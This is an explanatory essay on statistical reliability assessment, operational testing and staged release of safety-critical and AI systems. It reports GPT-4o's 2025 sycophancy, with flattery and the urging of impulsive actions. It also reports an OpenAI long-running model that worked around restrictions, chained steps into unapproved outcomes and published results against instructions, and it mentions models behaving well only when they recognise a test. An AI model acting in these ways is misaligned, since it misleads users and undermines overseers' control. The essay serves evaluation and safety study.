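Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong prior might come from a simple safety system, separate from the neural network, that can stop the car. Engineers can verify a small conventional program in ways they cannot verify a network. It is reasonable to hope this would work for failures that stopping the car prevents, but less so when stopping is itself the danger. Zhao and colleagues say that how to justify strong enough priors is still an unsolved problem.

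Littlewood and Strigini found the usual reasons for confidence in a program's reliability weak. If a company's development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should still expect a 1-in-12 chance that the next one falls short. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Bridge builders can allow for such errors by using thicker beams, but software has no obvious equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not dramatically.

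These limits matter most when the target failure rate is extremely low. Zhao and colleagues consider a less extreme target of at most one failure per 1,000 miles for a robot that inspects offshore rigs. With 90% prior confidence that the robot meets a goal ten times better, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, while the zero-failure bound requires about 3,000. Both distances are feasible. A short test can therefore show that failures are uncommon, which is enough if the fleet's owner can accept that failure rate.

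### When one clean test makes the next more likely

Both the zero-failure bound and the calculation above assume that each mile is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out what happens when an assessor is not completely sure that the trials are independent.

They used a model with two unknowns. One is x, the overall probability that a test fails. The other is λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, they are *positively correlated*, so that failures come in clusters and so do successes. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is:

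(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1)

With independent tests this shrinks steadily as n grows. At the other extreme, where λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the one before, and the chance of a clean run is simply 1 − x, however long the run. A system that fails one demand in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests. (A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to act.)

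Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor gives positive correlation any chance, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls towards zero as the number of failure-free tests grows. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), gives the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The table applies their model to this case, with a 5% chance of positive correlation and no chance of negative correlation.

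| Failure-free tests | Worst-case confidence if tests are certainly independent | Worst-case confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.9% | 43% |

Additional tests without a failure can lower confidence in a system. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about three times in 300,000. If it never fails, the assessor has to consider that the tests cannot reveal failures, since they may be too easy or the checker may be marking wrong answers as right. A chatbot that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would also produce a record with no failures.

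The fall in confidence to zero is a worst-case result. It assumes that the assessor's whole 5% doubt goes to the possibility that the tests are perfectly correlated and the system just misses the target. An assessor who gave that possibility less weight would stay more confident. The result supports the fairly modest advice that, after a very long run without failures, the tester should check the test before extending it.

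Confidence does not collapse in this way for systems that might have no faults, because a perfect system would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao have in mind the simple programs that shut down nuclear reactors. If the assessor is 70% confident that such a program has no faults, and again has a 5% doubt about correlation, worst-case confidence rises and levels off near 93%. They do not think software for automated vehicles can qualify, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

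In vehicle testing, a few failures can help show that failures are rare. If every test repeated the previous result, a failure could never be followed by a success, so seeing that sequence shows that the tests can register both. Confidence can then approach certainty after enough further miles without failure. Each additional failure greatly increases the miles required, and consecutive failures increase them more than isolated ones.

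The model links each test only to the one before, so it cannot represent a fault that returns every winter or a software update halfway through testing.

### The chance that the next demands go well

A fleet operator may care less about the failure rate than about whether the fleet will get through the next week without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the conservative method to this question. It derives an explicit formula for the lowest chance that a system will handle its next m demands without a failure, given the assessor's stated beliefs and the test results.

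One of their comparisons starts with an assessor who treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally likely. After 4,602 demands without a failure, this assessor can claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. A more cautious assessor assigns the same probabilities to three broad ranges (below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that) but makes no assumption about how the probability is spread within each. This assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure to make the same claim. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details the first assessor assumed without evidence. If one demand fails, the required totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

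If the cautious assessor states beliefs about only two ranges and the system fails even once, the worst-case chance is zero, no matter how many demands the system has handled. Salako and Muhammad consider this the right answer because such limited beliefs do not rule out a very unreliable system. With three ranges the assessor can do better, but needs evidence that the system is very reliable without being perfect.

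The formula therefore shows the drawback of a vague prior but does not supply a better one. Salako and Muhammad accept that for extremely low failure rates, the conservative method needs prior beliefs that strongly influence the result. Their calculation also assumes that demands are independent, so any doubt about correlation adds to the tenfold increase.

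## The case that only realistic use shows what a system does

The zero-failure bound assumes that the test and the fleet face the same mix of contexts. The argument for testing one copy doesn't settle which contexts the test should include, and people who test military equipment consider that choice the main difficulty. In their view, a system's failure rate depends on the context. A taxi's failure rate on dry roads, for example, differs from its rate on flooded ones, so a test predicts failure rates only for the contexts it includes.

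They therefore favour *operational testing*, in which ordinary users rather than engineers try the equipment in conditions as close as possible to real use. The same worry applies to AI. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), software that testers cannot see inside leads to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

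### How a rare context can dominate

A fleet's failure rate, to recall the earlier formula, is the sum over contexts of (share of exposure × failure rate there). Suppose ordinary roads make up 99.9% of a taxi fleet's miles, and the taxis fail there once per million miles. The other 0.1% of miles are on flooded roads, where they fail once per 100 miles. The fleet's rate is:

0.999 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/100 ≈ 11 failures per million miles

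A test without floods predicts one failure per million miles, but the fleet fails 11 times as often. With 3,000 taxis each driving 150 miles a day, the company expects a failure about every other day and gets about five a day. About 91% of the failures happen on flooded roads, which account for a thousandth of the miles. A longer test on dry roads would give a more precise estimate of the dry-road failure rate but would still miss these failures.

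Subtracting the test's rate from the fleet's shows where the error comes from:

fleet rate − test rate = sum over contexts of (fleet share − test share) × failure rate there

If taxis fail equally often on Mondays and Tuesdays, testing only on Mondays does no harm, because the error from overcounting Mondays cancels the error from leaving out Tuesdays. A test therefore only has to match the fleet's share of use in each context where failure rates differ. But the company can't know which contexts those are without some idea of how its taxis perform in places it hasn't tested.

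A tester with no idea how often taxis fail in untested contexts must allow for the possibility that they fail on every untested mile. A test that covers 99.9% of the fleet's miles can then support a claim no better than about one failure per 1,000 miles. To support a claim of one per million, the untested contexts would have to make up less than a millionth of the miles. Few people would assume a failure rate that high on untested miles, but any lower figure comes from judgement or other evidence.

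The shares are also uncertain. If floods cover 0.05% of miles, the fleet fails about six times as often as the dry-road test predicts, and if they cover 0.2%, about 21 times as often. Flooding is also uneven over the year. If all the flooded miles fell on 1% of days, there would be about 450 failures on each of those days, clustered like the hotel lock failures on 29 February.

### The rifle's powder and the missile battery's clock

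Tests can also leave out the conditions in which a system is most often used. The XM16E1, an early Army version of the M16 rifle, did well in trials with cartridges that used one type of gunpowder. The Army then adopted a different powder, which made the rifle fire faster than its designers intended and left more residue. In Vietnam, soldiers' rifles jammed in combat. A US House subcommittee chaired by Richard Ichord reported in 1967 that the Army had let the manufacturer, Colt, run acceptance tests with the old powder while most of the ammunition in the field contained the new one.

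Testing more rifles with the old powder would not have revealed this. But the Army also issued too few cleaning kits, and the early rifles had no chrome lining to protect the chamber from corrosion in a humid climate, so it is hard to say how many jams the right ammunition would have prevented.

The Patriot, a missile battery that shoots down aircraft and other missiles, failed because it had been switched on for too long. Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), explained the fault in a 1992 report, *Patriot Missile Defense*. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Because 0.1 has no exact binary form and the computer kept only 24 bits of it, the clock lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick.

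The radar used the clock's time to calculate where to look next for an incoming missile. After the system had run for an hour, the error shifted the radar's search window by 7 metres. After 100 hours, the clock was off by a third of a second and the window had shifted by 687 metres. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for more than 100 hours looked in the wrong place for an Iraqi Scud. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

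The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. Two weeks before the attack, data from Israel had shown the radar losing accuracy after eight hours, but Army officials assumed that other users did not run the system that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

This case partly supports the one-copy view, because every battery with that software had the defect and testers could have found it by running a single unit for four days. Running 20 units for five hours each would also have given 100 hours of testing, but each unit's search window would have moved by only about 34 metres. Adding up hours across units makes sense only if every hour is equally likely to reveal the defect. For the same reason, testers cannot replace a thousand-message conversation with a chatbot by holding a thousand conversations of one message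 each.

### The American rule

Under Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond *low-rate initial production*, a small first batch, until it has completed an initial operational test. GAO explained in a review of the practice that one purpose of this batch is to give testers examples that match or represent the production model.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must approve the test plan in writing and decides how many units to buy for the test. The contractor's employees may take part only in support roles they would also have in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or design documents does not count as an operational test.

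The law requires the weapon to complete the test but not to pass it. DOT&E reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The department must wait for that report before deciding on full production, but it may go ahead even if the report is bad. It may also send a weapon into operational use before making that decision, in which case DOT&E must report as soon as practicable. A European car authority, by contrast, must refuse approval to a vehicle type that poses a serious safety risk.

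### How often the tests fall short

Each year, DOT&E reports how many tests it judged adequate. The table combines figures from its report for the 2024 financial year and its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Financial years | Tests judged | Adequate | Partially adequate | Not adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2023 | 252 | 167 (66%) | 61 (24%) | 24 (10%) |
| 2024 | 28 | 18 (64%) | 4 (14%) | 6 (21%) |
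| 2025 | 26 | 16 (62%) | 6 (23%) | 4 (15%) |

About a third of tests therefore fell short in each period. DOT&E blamed the ten shortfalls in 2024 on too little operational testing before early fielding, tests that ended early or did not go to plan, too little data, and the omission of some relevant threats, such as cyberattack and jamming. The 2025 list repeats several of these causes and adds three: differences between the systems tested and those fielded (also the problem with the rifle), inadequate modelling and simulation, and limitations of test ranges and instruments.

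These figures measure how often realistic tests leave something out. Measuring how wrong the tests' predictions were would require comparing each test with the weapon's later record in service, and the annual counts don't include that comparison.

Even so, the tests find many problems. From 2016 to 2024, DOT&E judged 89 of 167 systems operationally effective, or 53%. It judged 77 of 159 suitable, a term that includes reliability, maintenance and training. In 2025 it judged four of 11 effective and three of 13 suitable. Common problems included immature software, poor reliability and weak defences against cyberattack. Some of these may have been known before the test, so the figures don't measure how many problems earlier engineering tests had missed.

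The 2025 results also cover a smaller oversight programme. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cut by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The oversight list shrank from 265 systems in September 2024 to 173 a year later, partly because DOT&E merged some entries.

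*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left staff with too much work and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times reports that by February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in a category meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. DOT&E's own staff warned that the armed services could use categories like this to avoid the tests the law requires.

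### Rules for military AI in service

A year before that, DOT&E had issued rules for testing AI in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), effective from December 2024. The manual requires testers to keep one set of test data that they never share with the developer. This set must represent real operations and include kinds of example that were absent from the training data. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the environment where the system will operate. Testers would then be checking the shares in the formula as well as the failure rates.

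Much of the manual concerns what happens after fielding. The programme's manager must write down in advance what will trigger further testing, and plan how to update the AI as missions change. Testers must plan how to spot changes in the system's design or surroundings, and name the performance measures they will recheck when sensors, data feeds or threats change. They must make it possible to detect *data drift*, in which a system's inputs gradually come to differ from those it learned from. They must also support ways to shut off a fielded system that misbehaves or return it to an earlier version.

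An equivalent plan for a Patriot battery might have triggered a new test as soon as someone ran the battery for longer than its designers expected, but only if the plan listed running time among the things to watch.

The manual focuses on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. It excludes *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, the kind used in chatbots, until test procedures for them mature. DOT&E has since announced that it will overhaul its policies, guidance and manuals, though with far fewer staff.

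### A sepsis alarm in another hospital

Medicine's version of operational testing is called *external validation*. Researchers take a model that worked on its developer's data and try it on patients from somewhere else.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an *area under the curve* between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and colleagues, found an area under the curve of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

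Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 843 of them and missed 1,709, or 67%. It also raised alerts in 6,128 stays without sepsis, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

That last figure depends on the ward as well as the model. The model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. With the same error rates on a ward where a fifth of patients had sepsis, about one alert in three would be right. A nurse there would have more reason to trust an alert than a nurse in Michigan using the same software.

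The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably has several causes. The Michigan team used its own definition of sepsis and its onset, which may explain part of the gap. Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But the need for local tuning is a reason not to rely on results from elsewhere. Epic later revised the model, so these figures apply to an earlier version.

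One model in one hospital is a narrow basis for a general claim. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published by Branden Lee and colleagues in 2025, compared the 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty had been recalled, some repeatedly, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% came within a year of authorisation.

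The recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had not reported clinical validation. Many medical devices reach the American market through a route that relies on similarity to an existing product and often requires no trial on patients. The lack of a trial could explain why faults were found so soon after the devices reached the market.

However, the devices in the study also differed in other ways. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be used in more hospitals, which would give each fault more chances to appear. A recall can also concern a part of the device other than its AI, and a faulty device that nobody reports never enters the records. The study is therefore better evidence that authorisation misses faults than of how many faults clinical testing would have caught.

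### What the records of real use leave out

An assessor learns little from real use unless somebody records it in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines the effect of counting failures without recording their type. Its example is an automated car's monitor, which checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm.

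The conservative Bayesian method can give a more optimistic answer when the assessor doesn't know which type of failure occurred than when they do. Suppose a good monitor would miss a danger once in a million decisions and raise a false alarm once in a billion, while a bad one would make each mistake five times in a million. After 100,000 decisions, the record shows one failure. If the assessor doesn't know its type, the bad monitor is about four times as likely as the good one to have produced that record. If the assessor knows it was a false alarm, which a good monitor almost never raises, the bad monitor is about 2,000 times as likely to have produced it.

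Salako and Muhammad calculated the size of this effect for an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions. The missing detail makes no difference as long as no failures occur. But if a failure occurs after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who considers its type may need about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who ignores the type.

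Even that figure assumes the assessor can state a minimum probability for each type of failure. If the assessor can state one only for the two types combined, worst-case confidence falls to zero after the first failure and stays there. These numbers are too large for any real test, so the direction of the error is what matters. To be safe, an assessor without the details should repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result.

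In this paper, "fidelity" means how detailed the records are, and the main results do not measure the effect of testing in the wrong conditions. But leaving out the context can mislead in a similar way. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier comparison by Popov, in which conservative assessments that ignored a car's operating modes were sometimes more optimistic than one that included them. Their own calculation applies to a single "operational slice", such as one software version driving within one speed band on dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights. They caution that the results hold only until the software or its environment changes significantly.

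They also point out that if the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To decide which, an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the braking, usually with a simulation. Even a record of real driving therefore relies partly on guesses about what would have happened.

### The cost of realism

One objection to realistic tests is that they are expensive and still small. DOT&E concedes the expense, and its 2025 report calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible", citing constraints that include safety, security, cost and logistics. It recommends simulation to fill the gaps, provided that testers check the simulations against physical tests. This also takes resources. Recent Navy programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence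 community had validated.

Realistic tests of machines that move usually require people, places and time. Chatbots are easier to test realistically, because developers can replay real past conversations to an unreleased model.

A small sample limits a realistic test as much as any other. In the flood example, suppose the company drives 100,000 miles in exactly the fleet's mix of conditions, so that only 100 of those miles are flooded. The test should produce 1.1 failures on average, and it has a one-in-three chance of producing none. That is too little data to distinguish a good taxi from a bad one. A test of ten million dry miles would be much more precise, with about ten failures, but its estimate of the fleet's failure rate would be 11 times too low.

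The company can do better by making its test deliberately unrepresentative. If it drives 1,000 of the ten million miles on flooded roads, it should see about ten failures there. It can then weight the failure rates on flooded and other roads by their shares of the fleet's mileage, and estimate about 11 failures per million miles, give or take three. DOT&E similarly recommends that testers use statistical design to choose conditions, to get the most from limited resources.

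This largely answers the objection for contexts the company has thought of and whose shares it can estimate. The rifle's testers could have used the new powder at little extra cost, and the Patriot's testers could have left one battery running for a week.

It does not help with a context that nobody has listed. A realistic trial may include such a context by chance, but if flooded roads make up 0.1% of miles, a 1,000-mile trial would include about one flooded mile and have roughly a 1% chance of a failure there. If the floods were spread evenly over the year, the fleet of 3,000 taxis would drive 450 flooded miles on its first day and fail four or five times.

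## The case for releasing in stages

*Staged release* limits the harm if a fleet fails in conditions that its developer did not list before launch. The developer starts small, with 20 taxis instead of 3,000 or a chatbot for 1% of users, and widens use only while the results stay good. Real use at each stage provides evidence that tests cannot.

OpenAI argues in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must also monitor use and be able to pause or reverse a release. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call incremental deployment "the only sure way of building up, gradually, evidence of sufficient safety".

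*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification in the same way. A new type may have made only about 1,000 test flights, while Airbus's A320 family had made over 62 million flights by the time of the paper. No test programme can support a forecast over that many flights. But at certification, regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

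Early use is particularly good at ruling out very bad surprises. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a system with a 90% chance of failing once in ten million missions and a 10% chance of failing once in 100. The overall chance of failure is then about one in 1,000 per mission, almost all of it from the possibility that the system is the bad one. After 500 missions without a failure, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of failure per mission to about one in 135,000, because the bad system would have had less than a 1% chance of completing them all without failing.

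### How far a clean record reaches

Suppose a fleet has completed an exposure T without a failure, and its owner plans a further exposure s. At a failure rate r, the chance of no failure in T is e^(−rT), and the chance of none in the whole of T + s is e^(−r(T+s)). If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next stage is clean is the ratio of these two, each summed over all possible rates:

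∫e^(−r(T+s))dr / ∫e^(−rT)dr = [1/(T+s)] / [1/T] = T/(T+s)

Littlewood and Strigini used the same formula for an observer with no prior opinion. For a growing fleet, it gives a 91% chance of a next stage without failures if that stage adds a tenth of all past exposure, 50% if it adds an equal amount, and 9% if it adds ten times as much.

By this formula, after a clean test of 300,000 miles, the second taxi company's full fleet, which drives 600,000 miles a day, has a one-in-three chance of a clean first day. If the company releases only 200 cars that day, they drive 30,000 miles and the chance is 91%.

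Small steps reduce the number of failures that happen before someone intervenes, though they do not make the software any safer. Twenty-five expansions of 10% each bring total exposure to nearly 11 times its starting level, and the chance that all 25 are free of failures is again about 9%. Under the same assumptions, a company that takes one tenfold step and never stops can expect ten failures on average, while one that takes the 25 small steps and halts after the first step with a failure can expect about one.

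### Starting with some confidence

Bishop and colleagues replace the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely with a single number, P, the assessor's confidence before release that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. As usual in conservative Bayesian inference, they give the remaining 1 − P to whichever failure rate makes the forecast most pessimistic. For a given rate r, the chance of a clean next stage is:

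[P + (1 − P)e^(−r(T+s))] / [P + (1 − P)e^(−rT)]

The confidence the assessor can claim is the lowest value this takes for any r. If P is 90% and the next stage is five times as long as past use, that confidence is 94%. The least favourable rate is about one failure in 2.7T. A system with that rate had a 69% chance of getting through past use without failing, but has only a 16% chance of getting through the next stage. This rate is the least favourable because a much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would be less likely to fail in the next stage.

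The table compares this method with the simple formula.

| Belief before release | Chance of a clean stage that adds a tenth | Chance if the stage equals all past use | Chance if it is ten times past use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure rate equally likely | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% sure there are no faults | At least 97% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 90% sure there are no faults | Over 99% | At least 97% | At least 93% |

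Bishop and colleagues also calculate how much prior confidence an assessor needs to claim 95% confidence in the next stage. The assessor needs 50% if the stage adds a fifth to past use, 82% for a doubling, 93% for a tenfold stage and 95% for a hundredfold one. For very large stages, then, the clean record adds almost nothing, and the developer is relying on what it believed before release.

A growing fleet also uses up its allowed operating time quickly. Suppose a mine runs five self-driving trucks for two years without a mishap, and that record supports a next stage with five times as much operating time, or 50 truck-years. Five trucks would take ten years to complete that stage, but if the owner starts adding ten trucks a month, the fleet will complete it in about ten months. In a similar example, adding only three vehicles a month for the first year lengthens the stage to about 15 months.

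The method requires a believable value of P. Bishop and colleagues think an assessor could have one for a simple job in a controlled place, such as a mine or factory, but not for cars on public roads. For cars, the assessor can instead use their confidence that the accident rate is below some very low limit, and the calculation still works approximately over short periods.

In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in each stage. Each stage can then involve up to three times as much driving as all earlier stages combined. The developer runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months allow 39 more, enough for nine cars to run for just over four months.

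The approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months. After that, the limit itself restricts how much the forecast can improve. An assessor whose only prior belief is that a system probably fails at most once in 1,000 demands cannot conclude that it is more reliable than that, even after a billion demands without a failure. To improve the forecast further, the developer needs other evidence, such as more simulation or verification.

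Confidence in a system before it operates can also be badly misplaced. *How to reason about Risk*, by the same three researchers, gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each pre-release check had shown.

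The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test material, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said its behaviour felt slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

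A larger trial would probably have given the same answer with more precision. The trial measured whether people liked the responses, and the fault was that they were too flattering. The training shared this weakness, because OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The company also went from a small trial to full release in about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

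Real use revealed the fault, and OpenAI could reverse it quickly, as supporters of staged release would hope. With a slower expansion, the fault might have affected fewer people. But that depends on whether the signs that staff noticed over the weekend would have been visible in a smaller group, which is not clear from OpenAI's account.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much smaller release. The company had trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and gave a limited number of staff access under monitoring. They saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed.

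Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. Evaluations built for shorter tasks gave a model little time to behave in these ways, and safeguards that checked one action at a time could miss the pattern. As with the Patriot's clock, more short tests would have been a poor substitute for a long one.

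OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

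This is a better example of staging than the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI found the problem before the public had the model. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. The replay used situations that OpenAI already knew about, and it did not publish the number of long tasks run before the pause or since. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how large a next stage the clean weeks would justify.

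Limiting the number of users also did not fully limit the consequences. In one case, the model published results on a public site despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. The harm seems to have been slight, but a small first stage protects outsiders only if each copy's reach is limited too.

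### What early use has to be like

A staged release helps predict later behaviour only if someone notices the failures. If the owner detects a fraction d of them, a record with no detected failures over an exposure T is only as informative as a fully observed record over dT. The chance that the next stage, of exposure s, has no failures then falls to dT/(dT + s). If users report one failure in ten, the chance of doubling the exposure without a failure drops from 50% to 9%. In the GPT-4o trial, the owner may have detected almost none of the sycophancy.

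Delay matters as well. If a company doubles its fleet every week and takes three weeks to recognise a fault, the fleet will be eight times as large by the time the company reacts.

The early users and places must also resemble the later ones, because a small shift in the mix can make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in a million ordinary conversations, but in one in 1,000 conversations with users in a personal crisis. If crisis conversations rise from 0.1% to 2% of use while total use doubles, the number of failures increases about twentyfold.

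OpenAI's staff and volunteer testers are both unusual groups of users. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give direct feedback before a release. These volunteers may describe problems in more detail than a thumbs-up rating provides, but a random sample of users would give a better estimate of the failure rate. Even a random sample goes out of date as usage changes. OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

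A small fleet also cannot reveal problems that arise from size, such as hundreds of taxis blocking the streets in the same hour.

The first failure must be tolerable, because in a staged release it happens to the public. A company can apologise for a wrong refund and continue, but a fatal crash is far more serious and also undermines much of the statistical case. In the bootstrapping method, one mishap removes all confidence. Bishop and colleagues think that is reasonable early on, when a safe car should have none. But a car that meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres still has about a 10% chance of one in its first ten million. If that happens, their method cannot distinguish bad luck from an unsafe car.

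*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a formula that allows for failures. The assessor who began 90% confident in the car's design goal needed 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% sure that it matches human drivers. If the car then kills someone, the formula requires about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to restore that confidence. It requires so many because the worst case includes the possibility that a good car would almost never kill anyone, which makes a death strong evidence that the car isn't good.

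After a death, the company would probably change the software too. Zhao and colleagues note that this could make the data from before the change obsolete.

### What carries over after an update

Strictly, a system needs a new record after each update. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too severe because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But small changes sometimes do, and some of Waymo's own fixes failed. It is hard to decide how much the old record should still count after an update.

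In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this depends on the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table assumes that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and that the assessor began with 90% confidence that it met its design goal. The last column uses the same formula but leaves out the old version's miles.

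| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Fatality-free miles the new version needs | Miles needed without the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 69 million |
| 99% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 194 million |

If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all 69 million miles carry over. A 1% doubt reduces their value to about 60 million miles. A 20% doubt reduces it to about 24 million, and the new version then needs far more driving than the old one did. If the assessor is 90% sure that the old version met its goal and 80% sure that the new one is no worse, the assessor can justify only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal without further assumptions.

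More clean miles on the old version do not always reduce the number required of the new one. As the old version's clean record becomes extremely long, the assessor has to consider that the old version may be exceptionally safe and the new one only ordinary. Unless the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, each further clean mile on the old version beyond some point increases the number required of the new one.

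How confident an assessor can be in a new version depends on what changed. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor and leaving everything else alone. The new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed, so there is little doubt that it is at least as safe. Repairing known defects gives a weaker guarantee, because a repair can introduce new ones. Retraining a network gives a weaker guarantee still. Zhao and colleagues warn that retraining changes which mistakes the safety monitor has to catch, so even an unchanged monitor may work less well. Each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

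A change of place or season weakens the record in a similar way. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that has driven through a winter and is about to drive through a summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter's driving and 9% of the summer's, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car has already handled 200 summer situations without a failure, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84% to 90% that it fails at most once in 1,000 situations, and further winter driving adds little. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

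Some of what a developer learns still applies after an update, without any such calculation. The developer can run tests built from past failures on every later version. OpenAI reports that improving its long-running model's results on such tests also led to safer behaviour in use. Evidence about how the previous version behaved also still applies to that version, which is a good reason to be able to return to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

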